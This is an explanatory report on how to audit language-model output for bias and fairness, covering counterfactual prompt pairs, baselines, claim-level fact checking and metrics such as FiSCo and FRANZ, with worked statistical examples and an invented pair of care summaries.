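# What a bias and fairness audit of AI-generated text must cover

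## What is a bias audit of generated text, and which parts of a text can it examine?

A bias audit of generated text is a planned test of whether a language model (a program that writes text in reply to a prompt) produces unfairly different text about or for different groups of people. The groups are often defined by characteristics that discrimination law protects, such as sex, race, age, religion and disability. The audit can examine any kind of text people ask a model to write, from job references to summaries of medical notes.

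*AI auditing* (2024) defines an audit as an independent assessment of a named target against stated expectations, with accountability as its aim. "Independent" here means that the assessors work separately from the engineers who built the system, though both may have the same employer. *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) also calls for evidence and for standards set in advance. Below, "audit" means a planned test of a system's outputs against a stated standard, reported so that others can check it. This definition is looser about independence and stricter about disclosure, and it can include studies that never use the word "audit".

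A weak audit can do harm by lending credibility to an inadequate system. *Compliant But Unsatisfactory* (2026), a paper on auditing standards for forensic DNA software, calls this "audit washing". One of its examples is New York City's law on AI hiring tools, under which an audit can meet the legal requirements without fully assessing bias.

### Disparity, bias and fairness

A disparity is a measured difference between groups, which may or may not be unfair. Writers sometimes use "bias" to mean the difference and sometimes to mean the unfairness. ISO/IEC's *Bias in AI systems and AI aided decision making* (2021) uses the broad sense, in which bias is any systematic difference in treatment. It leaves fairness undefined because the meaning varies too much with culture and context. In one of its examples, a university that hires mostly people with relevant qualifications is biased in this broad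 sense but can still be fair. Another example is a policy of rejecting every candidate, which is unbiased, though qualified applicants would rightly complain about it.

*Bias and Fairness in Large Language Models* (Gallegos, Rossi and colleagues, 2024) uses "social bias" more narrowly, to mean disparate treatment or outcomes that arise from historical and structural inequalities of power. Below, bias means a systematic disparity that is unfair by the audit's stated standard, and a fair text is one that meets that standard.

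Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, reviewed 37 fairness benchmarks for language models and found that 32 treat any difference between groups as a fault, without judging whether it is unfair. But treating groups identically is sometimes a mistake. The US military draft applies only to men, and a shop that bans headwear at work may have to make an exception for a hijab but not for a baseball cap. Anthis, Lum and colleagues (2024) write in *The Impossibility of Fair LLMs* that hardly anyone equates zero disparity with fairness.

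*Equitable Intelligence in Practice* (2026), an audit of models answering library reference questions, separates measuring differences in wording from judging whether those differences are fair. The researchers first trained a classifier to guess the patron's sex or race from the wording of the model's reply. If the guesses are no better than chance (50% for sex), the wording gives no sign of the group. If they are better, the researchers examine which words the classifier relied on and judge whether they reflect bias or a legitimate adjustment. Two replies can use indistinguishable vocabulary and still differ in how much they help, so a chance-level result does not show that the model helps all groups equally.

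Fairness research usually separates harms of allocation, which affect who gets resources such as jobs, loans or hours of home care, from harms of representation, which concern how a system portrays people. Harvey, Sheng and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Meeting Practitioner Needs When Measuring Representational Harms*, quote the standard definition of these harms, which covers showing some groups in a less favourable light, demeaning them, or failing to recognise that they exist. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) lists quality of service separately, for systems that work worse for some people.

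The way a text portrays people can affect who gets a job or other opportunity. *Fairness in Large Language Models* (Chu, Wang and Zhang, 2024) recounts an early test in which ChatGPT wrote recommendation letters for a "Kelly" and a "Joseph". The letters described Kelly as warm and well liked, and Joseph as a natural leader. That is a harm of representation, and if an employer then hires Joseph because of the letters, a harm of allocation follows. *Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory* (Corvi, Washington and colleagues, 2025) separates what a text does, such as stereotyping someone, from its effects in the world. An auditor who has only the letters can find the stereotype in them, but needs other evidence to find out whether it lost Kelly the job.

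### Why free text is harder to audit than a yes or no

A classifier that approves or rejects loans gives each applicant one label, so an auditor can compare the approval rates for men and women. If the lender knows who later repaid, the auditor can also compare error rates. Chu and colleagues point out that the usual measures of group fairness depend on labels of this kind, which a paragraph of prose does not have.

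A model asked ten times for a summary of the same notes may write ten different summaries, several of them good. An auditor therefore has no single output to count, and often no correct answer to compare it with. A well-known standard, counterfactual fairness, requires that a system's output stay the same if the person had belonged to another group. Rickman's *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care* (2025) notes that this standard was conceived for outputs that are easy to compare, such as insurance premiums. Requiring identical wording is far too strict for prose, since two runs of an unchanged prompt could fail the test. The auditor has to choose some property of the text and express it as a number, which leaves the text's other properties unmeasured.

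### Six components of a text

Six components cover most of what an auditor might choose to examine. Factual content consists of statements that someone can check against evidence or a source document ("he has heart failure"). Evaluation is language that judges a person, group or thing, including praise, blame and ascribed traits ("a determined woman"). Framing is how the text presents its content through word choice, emphasis, order, perspective, and who appears as the one acting. For example, "a carer washes him" and "he washes with a carer's help" can describe the same event, but the first presents the carer as the one acting and the second presents the man.

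An omission is relevant content that the text leaves out, so an auditor can detect it only by comparing the text with its source or with another text. A decision is the choice, score or recommendation in a response (such as "refer for a home visit"), not the prose that explains it. A refusal is a response that declines or deflects the request.

This list is this report's own working division, and other researchers divide the material differently. Rickman, for instance, separates the choice of topics from the language used about them. The components also overlap. "Despite her illness she copes well" involves three of them, because it states a fact, praises the woman, and uses word order to push the illness into the background. Leaving something out changes the emphasis of what remains, so an omission is often framing too. An auditor can score such a sentence under each component that applies,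 so there is little use in arguing about which one it belongs to.

A small experiment shows why an audit should score the components of a text separately. In *Equal Access, Unequal Interaction*, Amiri-Margavi, Gholami Davodi and colleagues (2026) asked two models from 2024, GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 70B, for career advice on 30 tasks. They wrote eight versions of each task, which opened by describing the user as younger or older, male or female, and US-born or immigrant. Neither model refused anyone, so an audit of refusals alone would have found no difference between the groups. But GPT-4 hedged significantly more, with words such as "might" and "could", when the user was a younger man, and the emotional tone of Llama's answers varied across the groups. The evidence about tone is limited because the researchers collected only one response for each prompt and identity.

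### A constructed example

The following example is invented, and no model wrote it. A social worker's notes describe an 82-year-old who lives alone and has heart failure. The person has fallen twice in the past month and cannot bathe alone, so a carer comes every morning to help. The social worker found the person cheerful and determined. Two copies of the notes differ only in the name, "Mr Smith" or "Mrs Smith", and the matching pronouns. A model summarises each copy.

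> Mr Smith is 82, lives alone and has heart failure. He has fallen twice in the past month. He is unable to bathe without a carer.

> Mrs Smith is 82, lives alone and has heart failure. She is a cheerful, determined woman. She bathes every morning with a carer's help.

Every sentence in both summaries is true to the notes. They still differ in three components.

| Component | Mr Smith | Mrs Smith |
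|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | No judgement of character | "Cheerful, determined" |
| Framing | Bathing appears as something he cannot do | Bathing appears as something she does |
| Omission | Falls included; good spirits left out | Falls left out |

Checking the facts would turn up no error in either text. Neither contains a decision or a refusal, so those components have nothing to show. But a care manager with one visit to allocate, and only the summaries to go on, would probably send it to Mr Smith. The two omissions are also unequal in weight: his good spirits have little bearing on how much care he needs, and her falls have a great deal. (Rickman found a related pattern in one model's summaries of real care records.)

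### The basic procedure

A difference between two summaries could be a fluke. To find out whether it is systematic, the auditor begins with counterfactual pairs, which are prompts identical except for a group cue such as a name or pronoun. *EQUITRIAGE* (2026), an audit of emergency-department triage, changed the patient's gender and first name but kept the complaint, vital signs, medical history, medications and allergies the same. It left out cases where a swap would make no clinical sense, such as pregnancy or prostate complaints. It also ran versions that changed only the gender or only the name, to see which cue mattered.

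The Smith pair differs in implied marital status as well as gender, because "Mrs" implies that the person is or has been married and "Mr" does not. A careful auditor would add "Ms Smith".

The auditor then collects several responses to each version of a prompt, because a model can answer the same prompt differently each time. *Auditing demographic bias in AI-based emergency police dispatch* (2026) ran each of 15 scenario pairs 30 times per version, on eleven models and in two languages, for a total of 19,800 classifications. The sampling settings should be in the published protocol, which is the full set of choices behind a score: prompts, settings, components, scorers and thresholds. Gallegos and colleagues report that changing the settings alone can reverse a conclusion about bias on the same test set.

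Then the auditor scores one component. For omission in the Smith case the question could be: does the summary leave out the falls? A person can answer that, or a keyword search, or an LLM judge, which is a language model used to label another model's text. Suppose the auditor collects 100 summaries from each version of the notes, and the falls are missing from 28 of Mrs Smith's and 10 of Mr Smith's. The disparity is the difference between the two rates:

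$$D = p_{\text{Mrs}} - p_{\text{Mr}} = 0.28 - 0.10 = 0.18$$

The gap is 18 percentage points. With 100 summaries on each side, the 95% interval is roughly 7 to 29 points, so the gap is unlikely to be zero, though its size is uncertain. This result comes from only one set of notes, and a real audit would repeat the test over many sets.

Whether an 18-point gap is too large depends on the standard. Group fairness, as Gallegos and colleagues formalise it, requires that the chosen measure differ between groups by no more than some tolerance ε. The model fails if ε is 0.05 but passes if ε is 0.20, and the data do not determine which value to use. One of the twelve practitioners Harvey and colleagues interviewed described getting a number from such a tool and then having to ask "when will this number become problematic?"

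An audit that changes a demographic detail in a prompt should also measure how often answers change when that detail stays the same, a comparison auditors often leave out. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, and the model DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer in 14.9% of them. When they reworded a sentence and left the gender alone, 14.1% of the answers changed. The two rates are statistically indistinguishable, so the 14.9% figure alone does not show that the model is sensitive to gender. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) observes that clinical audits rarely make even the simplest check of this kind, running the identical prompt again to see how many answers change.

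For the Smiths, the control would be a third set of notes, a copy of Mr Smith's with about as many words changed as in the gender swap but the same meaning. If 25 in 100 summaries of this copy omitted the falls, instead of 10, wording alone could account for most of the gap.

This objection applies most strongly to audits that count changed answers. If answers change in 15 of 100 pairs, eight in the woman's favour and seven in the man's, the share of changed answers is 15%, but the group rates differ by only one percentage point because changes in opposite directions cancel. Some findings remain even with a proper baseline. When Yang and colleagues applied theirs to a task of guessing occupations from short biographies, they still found a clear gender bias in a consistent direction.

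The scoring step can also use older metrics, which Gallegos and colleagues sort into three types: word distributions, word lists and classifiers. Distribution metrics compare how often words occur with each group. One example is the logarithm of the ratio of a word's frequency alongside feminine terms to its frequency alongside masculine ones, which is zero when the two frequencies are equal. Over many Smith summaries, "unable" and "fallen" would occur more often with masculine terms and "cheerful" with feminine ones, but the counts would not show that both sets of notes recorded the falls, or that the two sentences about bathing report the same fact. Word-list metrics count matches with a fixed vocabulary, often of insults or hurtful terms, and neither summary contains any. Classifier metrics use a second model to rate the text for toxicity or sentiment. Toxicity would be close to zero for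 both Smiths. Sentiment would probably be higher for Mrs Smith, which would make her look favoured even though her summary omits the falls.

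## How do audits test factual content for unfairness?

The usual way to score factual content comes from research on hallucinations, which are false statements that a model presents as true. A program splits a text into short statements, looks for evidence for each one, and reports the share that the evidence supports. A bias audit does this for texts about different groups and compares the shares. Choices at each step can produce a gap between groups or hide one.

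### Checking a text claim by claim

The program first has a language model rewrite the text as a list of atomic claims, each of which states a single piece of information. "Mr Smith is 82 and lives alone" becomes "Mr Smith is 82" and "Mr Smith lives alone". A model then compares each claim with the evidence, which may be a source document (such as the social worker's notes), an encyclopedia article or a set of search results. If the text contains T claims and the evidence supports S of them, the score is

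$$P = \frac{S}{T}$$

Researchers call this share factual precision. The auditor averages P over the texts about each group and subtracts one average from the other. The auditor should count each text as one observation because the claims within it are not independent. For example, a summary that mixes up two patients can get ten claims wrong at once.

Suppose a model summarises the Smith notes again and makes some mistakes. According to the notes, the person has fallen twice in the past month and a carer comes every morning.

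> Mr Smith is 82, lives alone and has heart failure. He has fallen twice in the past month, and a carer comes every evening.

> Mrs Smith is 82, lives alone and has heart failure. She has fallen three times in the past month, and a carer comes every evening.

Both summaries get the carer's hours wrong, and Mrs Smith's also gets the number of falls wrong. The scores depend on how finely the program splits the text.

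| Split | Mr Smith | Mrs Smith | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences | 1 of 2 (50%) | 1 of 2 (50%) | 0 points |
| Clauses | 4 of 5 (80%) | 3 of 5 (60%) | 20 points |
| Smallest possible claims | 7 of 8 (87.5%) | 6 of 8 (75%) | 12.5 points |

If each whole sentence counts as one claim, each text has one true claim and one false one, so Mrs Smith's extra error disappears. Splitting the texts into the smallest claims turns "has fallen three times in the past month" into a true claim (she has fallen in the past month) and a false one (the number of falls is three). The carer's visits become three claims, of which only the time of day is false. The gap moved from 0 to 20 to 12.5 points, even though the program used the same rule for both texts in every row. An auditor should therefore fix the rule before seeing any results, and report the number of errors alongside the share.

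*DecMetrics* (Huang, 2025) proposes three tests of how well a text has been split into claims. Completeness requires the claims together to cover everything in the original text. Correctness requires each claim to follow from that text, whether or not the claim is true. Semantic entropy penalises repetition by grouping claims with the same meaning and measuring how evenly they spread over the groups, so four distinct claims score 2 bits and two pairs of paraphrases score 1. A program that returns the whole text as a single claim passes the first two tests but scores zero on the third. The correctness test matters because the model that splits the text can correct a mistake without anyone noticing. In Huang's example, it turns a false statement about a man named Lanny Flaherty into a correct one about his date of birth, which makes the text look more accurate than it was.

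Even a fixed rule does not give stable results. Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026), in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, ran the claim-checking tool VeriScore twice on the same responses, and it produced identical lists of claims for fewer than half of them. Changing the evidence had a larger effect. VeriScore checks claims against web search results, and when the researchers used the subject's Wikipedia article instead, precision on biographies fell by about 20 points for the models that wrote at length.

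The cause of that drop is important for a bias audit. The tool gives a true claim with no supporting evidence the same label as a false claim. Two of the researchers labelled 300 claims by hand, and where they agreed with each other, VeriScore was right about 97% of the claims it accepted but only 65% of those it rejected. If the evidence is thinner for one group, the tool will wrongly reject more claims about that group. Suppose that 90% of a model's claims about men and 90% of its claims about women are true, and that false claims never find support. If the search finds evidence for 95% of the true claims about men and 80% of those about women, the scores are

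$$P_{\text{men}} = 0.90 \times 0.95 = 0.855 \qquad P_{\text{women}} = 0.90 \times 0.80 = 0.72$$

In this invented example, the audit reports a gap of 13.5 points even though the model is equally accurate about both groups. A similar gap could occur in a real audit, because Wikipedia represents notable men and women unequally, as Rhue, Goethals and Sundararajan (2024) point out in *Evaluating LLMs for Gender Disparities in Notable Persons*. The Smith audit avoids this problem because one set of notes covers both patients. An auditor who relies on the web can have people check a sample of the rejected claims from each group.

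An audit also needs a rule for scoring responses that contain no claims. One of the models that Amatya and colleagues tested tended to give one-word answers to general requests for information. Its precision was 10.1% when they counted responses without claims as zero, and 78.1% when they left them out. If a model gives evasive answers more often about one group, leaving out responses without claims can hide that difference from the factual score.

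Padding has the opposite effect, because a true but irrelevant claim raises precision as much as a useful one. When Amatya and colleagues removed irrelevant claims, precision fell by 4 to 7 points on biographies and by 11 to 15 on general requests. A model that padded its texts about one group with safe, irrelevant claims would appear more accurate about that group.

### Who gets remembered and who gets credit

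Some factual questions are easier to score because the answer is a single name. Rhue and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 who founded certain start-ups from a Forbes list, who won each Nobel Prize, and who won the Oscars for best actor and best actress. They asked each question five times at each of three temperatures (a setting that controls how random the output is). They counted an answer with the right surname as recalled and divided the misses into hallucinations, where the model gave a wrong name, and declinations, where it gave none. Both models are now old, but the study still illustrates why an audit should score these outcomes separately.

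The miss rates at the lowest temperature were as follows.

| People | GPT-3.5, women | GPT-3.5, men | GPT-4, women | GPT-4, men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Founders | 94.0% | 95.0% | 60.9% | 65.8% |
| Oscar winners | 37.5% | 29.2% | 3.1% | 2.3% |
| Nobel winners | 24.1% | 35.2% | 2.0% | 4.3% |

GPT-3.5 recalled men better than women among Oscar winners, but women better than men among Nobel winners. The researchers suggest that fame explains this. Female Nobel winners had on average 260% more search results than male ones, while female Oscar winners had 17% fewer than male ones. If so, the apparent gaps between the sexes are partly due to differences in fame.

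The founders show two other ways to misread a disparity. The gap between men and women was 1 point for GPT-3.5 and 4.9 points for GPT-4, so by that measure the older model was fairer. But it was wrong about nearly everyone, which leaves little room for a gap. GPT-4's lower miss rate for women also hides a difference in how it failed. It declined more often when the founder was a man and gave a wrong name more often when the founder was a woman. An audit of recall alone would report that women did better, though the model was also more likely to credit a woman's company to somebody else. (The researchers inferred the founders' sex from their first names, so some of the labels may be wrong.)

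In *Attribution Bias in Large Language Models*, Berman, Chang and colleagues (2026) compiled two datasets of quotations and tried to control for fame by matching the quoted authors across groups by the number of Google results for their names. One dataset has 7,964 quotations, divided equally among Black men, Black women, white men and white women. The other has 7,656, divided equally among Asian, Black, Latino and white authors. They tested eleven models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude 4.6 Sonnet.

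When the prompt asked who wrote a quotation, even the best models were usually wrong. GPT-5.1 named the right author for 26.7% of the quotations in the first dataset. GPT-5.1 and Claude 4.6 Sonnet were about ten percentage points more accurate for white men than for any other group. In the second dataset, nine of the eleven models were at least twice as accurate for white authors as for Asian or Latino authors.

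A second prompt asked for a brief summary of the context in which the quotation was written, and did not mention the author. GPT-5.1 named nobody in 47.1% of its answers about quotations from white men, 59.8% for Black men, 60.3% for white women and 63.9% for Black women. The researchers call this suppression, which suggests that the model knows the author and leaves the name out, but a model that does not know the author will also give no name.

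Another version of the test helps to separate these explanations. The researchers gave the model a list of five quotations with their authors, including the quotation being tested, and counted how often it still failed to name the right author. GPT-5.1 failed for 3.6% of white men's quotations and 3.9% of Black women's, so most of its earlier gap between these groups probably came from missing knowledge. In the second dataset, it still failed more often for Asian authors (12.1%) than for white authors (4.2%). Llama-4 Maverick failed for 15.1% of white men's quotations and 25.6% of Black women's even though the prompt contained the answers, so missing knowledge cannot explain this gap.

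Matching people by Google results accounts for how often the web mentions them, but a model's ability to recognise a quotation probably depends on how often that quotation appears in its training data. White men's quotations may circulate more widely than those of equally famous women, which would explain some of the accuracy gap, though the women would still get less credit.

### Comparing groups without a reference answer

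Many requests, such as those for career advice, have no correct answer to check against, but an auditor can still compare the content of the responses. *Quantifying Fairness in LLMs Beyond Tokens* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces a method for this called FiSCo. It splits two responses into claims and checks whether the other response entails each claim (if the response is true, the claim must be), contradicts it, or does neither. In the main version, the similarity of the two responses is the share of all their claims that the other response entails.

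The two summaries of the Smith notes in the first section are an example. Mr Smith's summary makes five claims: he is 82, lives alone, has heart failure, has fallen twice in the past month and cannot bathe without a carer. Mrs Smith's makes six: she is 82, lives alone, has heart failure, is cheerful, is determined and bathes every morning with a carer's help. Each summary entails the first three claims of the other and, on a strict reading, none of the rest. The similarity is therefore 6/11, or about 0.55, even though the notes support every claim in both summaries.

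A similarity of 0.55 means little without a comparison, because two summaries of Mr Smith's notes might differ just as much. FiSCo therefore collects k responses for each group and compares two sets of pairs. There are k² pairs with one response from each group, and k(k−1) pairs in which both responses come from the same group. If the model treats the groups differently, pairs from different groups should be less similar than pairs from the same group. The test statistic is that of Welch's t-test, a standard test for whether two averages differ:

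$$t = \frac{\bar S_{\text{between}} - \bar S_{\text{within}}}{\sqrt{\dfrac{\sigma_b^2}{N_b} + \dfrac{\sigma_w^2}{N_w}}}$$

Here the numerator is the difference between the two average similarities, σ² is the variance of each set of similarities, and N is the number of pairs in the set. With ten responses per group there are 100 pairs between groups and 90 within them. Suppose the average similarity is 0.62 between groups and 0.68 within them, and both standard deviations are 0.15. Then

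$$t = \frac{0.62 - 0.68}{0.15\sqrt{1/100 + 1/90}} \approx -2.75$$

This corresponds to a p-value of about 0.007. Xu and colleagues use a cut-off of 0.05, so FiSCo would flag the question as biased.

They applied the method to nine models from 2024 or earlier, using prompts that asked for advice or for a description of a named person. For gender, it flagged 32% of the questions for Llama 3 8B, 14% for GPT-4o and 5% for Claude 3 Sonnet. With a cut-off of 0.05, a well-calibrated test flags about 5% of questions even when a model treats the groups identically, so Claude 3 Sonnet's result is what chance alone would produce.

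FiSCo's t-test assumes that the similarities are independent of each other, but the 190 in the example are not, because they come from only 20 responses. An auditor could avoid this assumption by shuffling the group labels among the 20 responses many times and checking how often the shuffled data give a difference at least as large. A small p-value also doesn't measure the size of a difference, and with enough responses even a trivial difference will become significant. The score also doesn't show which group got the better answers.

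The researchers tested whether FiSCo could detect differences they had built in, and it gave the right answer 70% of the time, compared with 67% for the next best method. In one test, the woman was a recent graduate and the man was middle-aged with over ten years of experience. Good advice for these two people should differ, so the test shows FiSCo can detect a difference in content, but not that the difference is unfair.

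A simpler approach is to set a minimum similarity. *Toward Systematic Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Parziale, Catolino and colleagues, 2025) does this with a framework called CAFFE. CAFFE generates counterfactual pairs of prompts, and a pair fails if its two responses are less similar than a threshold the tester chooses. The paper's worked example uses a threshold of 0.7, but its experiments use 0.9. The choice greatly affects the results. When GPT-4o mini answered questions, the median similarity was 0.825, so most pairs failed at 0.9 but would have passed at 0.7.

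The choice of similarity measure matters even more. At the 0.9 threshold, GPT-4o mini failed 75.05% of the tests under latent semantic analysis, which compares texts using patterns in which words tend to occur together. It failed at most 6.32% under a measure that uses BERT, an older language model, to represent the meaning of each text. Parziale and colleagues chose latent semantic analysis because it flagged the most cases. But they had no independent judgement of which responses were unfair, so most of those failures may be false alarms.

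CAFFE also lacks a baseline like FiSCo's within-group comparison, so a pair can fail just because the model's wording varies from one response to the next.

### When a difference between groups is accurate

In one of CAFFE's sample pairs, the first prompt is about how emotional sensitivity affects the lives of gay men, and the second is about how it affects straight men. Well-informed answers might discuss different stereotypes and social pressures for each group, but CAFFE would count the pair as a failure if the texts differed enough. Parziale and colleagues accept that varied responses can be appropriate and leave the final judgement to the tester, but with thousands of failed pairs, a tester can review only a sample.

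Wang and colleagues found the same problem in most of the fairness benchmarks they reviewed, and they call it a lack of difference awareness. An audit can allow for legitimate differences by using two sets of paired questions. In one set the correct answer depends on the group, as with the US military draft, and in the other it does not, as with the dose of a medicine that works the same way in everyone. A model that ignores group membership gets a perfect score on the second set and fails the first, while a model that always gives different answers does the reverse. The audit should report a separate score for each set, because an average would hide these opposite faults. Someone must also decide in advance which set each question belongs to. This is easy for the draft, because the law settles it, but much harder for the question about emotional sensitivity.

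*Fact-or-Fair* (Huang, Yuhang Yan and colleagues, 2025) separates questions about groups from questions about individuals. It uses 19 US statistics, including income, crime rates and life expectancy, most of them broken down by both sex and race. An objective query asks which group has the highest or lowest value, and the model should give the true answer. A subjective query describes a situation involving particular people. For example, a supermarket security guard has to guess which of four people is least likely to have been involved in a recent theft, knowing only their names, ages, sexes and races. For these queries, the researchers hold that the model should not apply group statistics to individuals, so its choices over many trials should be spread evenly across the groups.

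They score objective queries by accuracy, the share of correct answers. For evenness they use entropy, which is 0 when a model always names the same group and 1 when it names all groups equally often:

$$S_E = -\frac{1}{\log k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} p_i \log p_i$$

Here k is the number of groups and p_i is the share of answers that name group i. (The full score averages this over all the statistics.)

The researchers then prove that accuracy limits entropy. Take one question with k possible answers, and suppose that the model gives the correct one in a share a of its attempts. The other k−1 answers divide the remaining 1−a between them. Entropy is highest when they divide it equally. To show this, the proof maximises entropy with the total of the wrong answers held at 1−a, and the resulting condition, log p = λ − 1 with λ a constant, is the same for every wrong answer. Each therefore has the share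 (1−a)/(k−1). Substituting this into the formula gives the highest entropy that a model with accuracy a can reach:

$$g_k(a) = -\frac{1}{\log k}\left[a\log a + (1-a)\log\frac{1-a}{k-1}\right]$$

Suppose a model is asked which of four racial groups has the highest life expectancy. If it guesses at random, it is right 25% of the time and can reach an entropy of 1. If it is right 70% of the time, it reaches its highest possible entropy, 0.68, by naming each of the other three groups in 10% of its answers. The maximum falls to 0.31 at 90% accuracy and to 0 at 100%.

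The proof correctly shows that a model cannot give both accurate and evenly spread answers to the same question. A model can still do well on both the objective and the subjective queries, because they are different questions. Evenness is the aim only for the subjective queries, and nobody needs evenly spread answers to a question about life expectancy. GPT-4o got 95.56% of the objective queries about sex right and scored 98.39 out of 100 for fairness on the subjective ones. Its accuracy on race was only 54.62%, though this was still the best of the six language models, all from 2024.

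That fairness score combines entropy with a measure of how similar a model's answers are when the question asks for the highest value and when it asks for the lowest. A perfect result on either part gives a perfect total. A model that answers "male" to every question has an entropy of 0 but gives identical answers to both versions, so it receives a perfect score. The researchers defend this by arguing that such a model favours neither sex. The argument is weak where only one of the two questions has consequences. For example, if an employer asks which candidate is most likely to succeed, a model that always picks a man disadvantages women, even if it would also pick a man as the least likely to succeed.

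In some versions of the subjective queries, the prompt began by stating which groups have the highest and lowest values of the statistic. When asked for the person most likely to fit, GPT-4o chose someone from the highest-ranking race in 49.58% of cases, against 25% by chance, and someone from the highest-ranking sex in 66.26%, against 50%. Although the statement was true, it changed the model's choices among individuals about whom it had almost no information.

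Whether it is unfair to judge a person by a group statistic depends on what the judgement is for. A guard who suspects someone of theft because of a crime statistic treats that person unjustly. But if an illness kills more men than women, a doctor who considers a patient's sex when estimating risk is using relevant evidence. *Fact-or-Fair* includes statistics on crime and mortality and applies the same rule of evenness to both. An auditor who uses the benchmark should decide whether that rule makes sense for each statistic.

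### What a purely factual audit misses

Both summaries in the first Smith pair would score 100% for precision. A tool like VeriScore extracts only claims it classifies as verifiable, so it might drop "cheerful, determined" before scoring. If it kept the phrase, it would count the praise as two more correct claims for Mrs Smith, because the notes support it. The two differently framed statements about bathing would each count as one correct claim.

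Precision also does not drop when a summary leaves something out. Some audits therefore add a measure of recall that Amatya and colleagues define as min(1, S/K), where S is again the number of supported claims and K is the number that a full answer should contain. This penalises short texts but counts all true claims equally. Mrs Smith's summary could make up the shortfall by adding that she is in her eighties and still omit her two falls. FiSCo would register the falls as a difference between the summaries, but would give them no more weight than her cheerfulness. To detect that omission, an auditor has to decide beforehand that the falls matter and check for them specifically.

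## How do audits measure evaluation and framing?

To score evaluation, an auditor needs a rule for deciding which words express a judgment about somebody. Scoring framing requires rules for features such as whose viewpoint the text is written from and who is presented as responsible. Linguists have developed such rules for human writing, and auditors have recently turned several of them into instructions for LLM judges.

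### Counting words that judge

Appraisal Theory, which the linguists Martin and White set out in 2005, sorts expressions of attitude into three categories. Affect covers feelings ("she is happy at home"), judgement covers people's behaviour or character ("a brave woman"), and appreciation covers things and performances ("an excellent care plan"). The theory also describes how writers strengthen or soften an evaluation ("utterly confused", "slightly confused") and how they bring in other people's views ("her son says she copes well").

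In the first pair of Smith summaries, "determined" is a judgement. "Cheerful" could be affect, if it describes how Mrs Smith felt that day, or a judgement of her character. Either way, her summary contains two positive evaluations and Mr Smith's contains none. An auditor can compare the average number of positive and negative evaluations across many summaries of each version of the notes. "Unable to bathe without a carer" is harder to classify because it reports a fact that some readers would also take as a negative judgement of what he can do.

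Trained people often disagree about such cases. Imamovic, Knierim and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges in annotations by humans and LLMs*, describe an earlier study in which two annotators marked evaluative expressions in book reviews. Their F-scores, where 1 is perfect agreement, were 0.70 for which words were evaluative, 0.59 for judgement and 0.52 for affect. Imamovic and colleagues had students label whole sentences from TED talks, so they didn't have to decide where an evaluation began and ended, but the students still did not agree closely. Language models came closest to the labels of an experienced linguist, with a best F-score of 0.77 after fine-tuning (extra training on labelled examples).

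An audit can avoid many of these disputes by counting all positive evaluations together, but the total can hide differences in what people are praised for. In the recommendation letters for Kelly and Joseph, "warm" and "a natural leader" are both positive judgements of a person, so the two letters could have the same total. To find the difference, the auditor has to separate the judgements by type, for example into those about warmth and those about competence.

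### The grammar of stereotypes

A sentence can also convey a stereotype through its grammar. *Detecting Linguistic Indicators for Stereotype Assessment with Large Language Models* (Görge, Mock and Allende-Cid, 2025) turns a sociolinguistic theory of stereotypes into a checklist. One of its examples, "Women can't drive in the rain", combines a label for a group with a claim about the group as a whole, which makes it a generic statement. Because it doesn't say how many women it applies to, one woman who drives well in the rain does not refute it.

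The checklist covers both the label and the claim. The examples in the last row are invented.

| Marker | Stronger sign of a stereotype | Weaker sign |
|---|---|---|
| Scope of the label | A whole group ("women") | One person ("she") |
| Form of the label | Noun ("Asians") | Adjective ("he is black") |
| Wording of the claim | Abstract ("she is aggressive") | Concrete ("she kicks him") |
| Explanation | None ("he missed his appointment") | Given ("he missed it because his bus broke down") |

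The row on explanations reflects how people tend to explain behaviour that surprises them and leave expected behaviour unexplained. An auditor could therefore check whether a model explains the same lapse more often for one group than for another.

Görge and colleagues weighted the markers using 100 stereotyped sentences that people had already ranked by strength. Whether the label covered a whole group had the most influence on the rankings, followed by the label's connotation and then by how abstract the claim was. Because all 100 sentences were stereotypes, the weights show what makes a stereotype seem stronger but not what separates a stereotype from a harmless sentence. For example, "Women have a higher life expectancy than men" attributes a lasting characteristic to a whole group, as a stereotype does, but it is true. An auditor who counts generic statements should check whether they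 are accurate before treating them as bias.

A model can also include a generalisation in a text about one person. For example, a summary might state that Mrs Smith, "like many women of her age, plays down her problems". A judge can search for such sentences in both sets of Smith summaries, and a higher rate in one set would be a disparity in framing even if neither set contained an insult. The older models that Görge and colleagues tested as judges applied the checklist with average accuracies of up to 83%. They did better on the labels than on the claims, and they often confused the connotation of a label with the sentiment of the whole sentence.

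### FRANZ: four features of a response

*Not What, But How* (Pawar, Masud and colleagues, 2026) introduced FRANZ, an automated framework with four dimensions for scoring how a model presents an answer. The examples here are invented, except the one about frustration.

| Dimension | Question for the judge | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Cultural positioning | Does the response speak as a member of the community? | "We usually bring sweets" (insider); "Indians usually bring sweets" (outsider) |
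| Anthropomorphism | Does it present the model as a person? | "I understand how frustrating that is" |
| Generalising language | Does it attribute a trait to a whole group? | "Koreans respect their elders" |
| Conversational maxims | Does it follow the norms of cooperative conversation? | A short, relevant answer to a short question |

For anthropomorphism, the judge checks for nine cues, including empathy, emotion and claims to a personal history. The maxims come from the philosopher Paul Grice. In FRANZ, quality requires a response to seem genuine and reliable. Quantity requires it to give enough information without excess, relation requires it to stay on topic, and manner requires it to be readable, brief and well organised.

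Pawar and colleagues left factual correctness out of all four dimensions, including the maxim of quality, to keep a model's stance separate from its knowledge. If a model invents a wedding custom and describes it with "we", FRANZ should still label the response as an insider's. An audit that uses FRANZ therefore needs another test for false claims.

The researchers collected about 376,000 questions from 57 Reddit communities and assigned them to 19 topics and seven countries (India, China, the Philippines, the United States, South Korea, Russia and Turkey). Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 3 12B and Ministral 3 14B, three models whose parameters anyone can download, each answered every question, producing about 1.1 million responses in total. A separate LLM judge assessed each dimension. It received the question, the response and a rubric, but not the name of the model. The judge was Llama 3.1 8B for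 every dimension except generalising language, where it was the larger Llama 3.1 70B.

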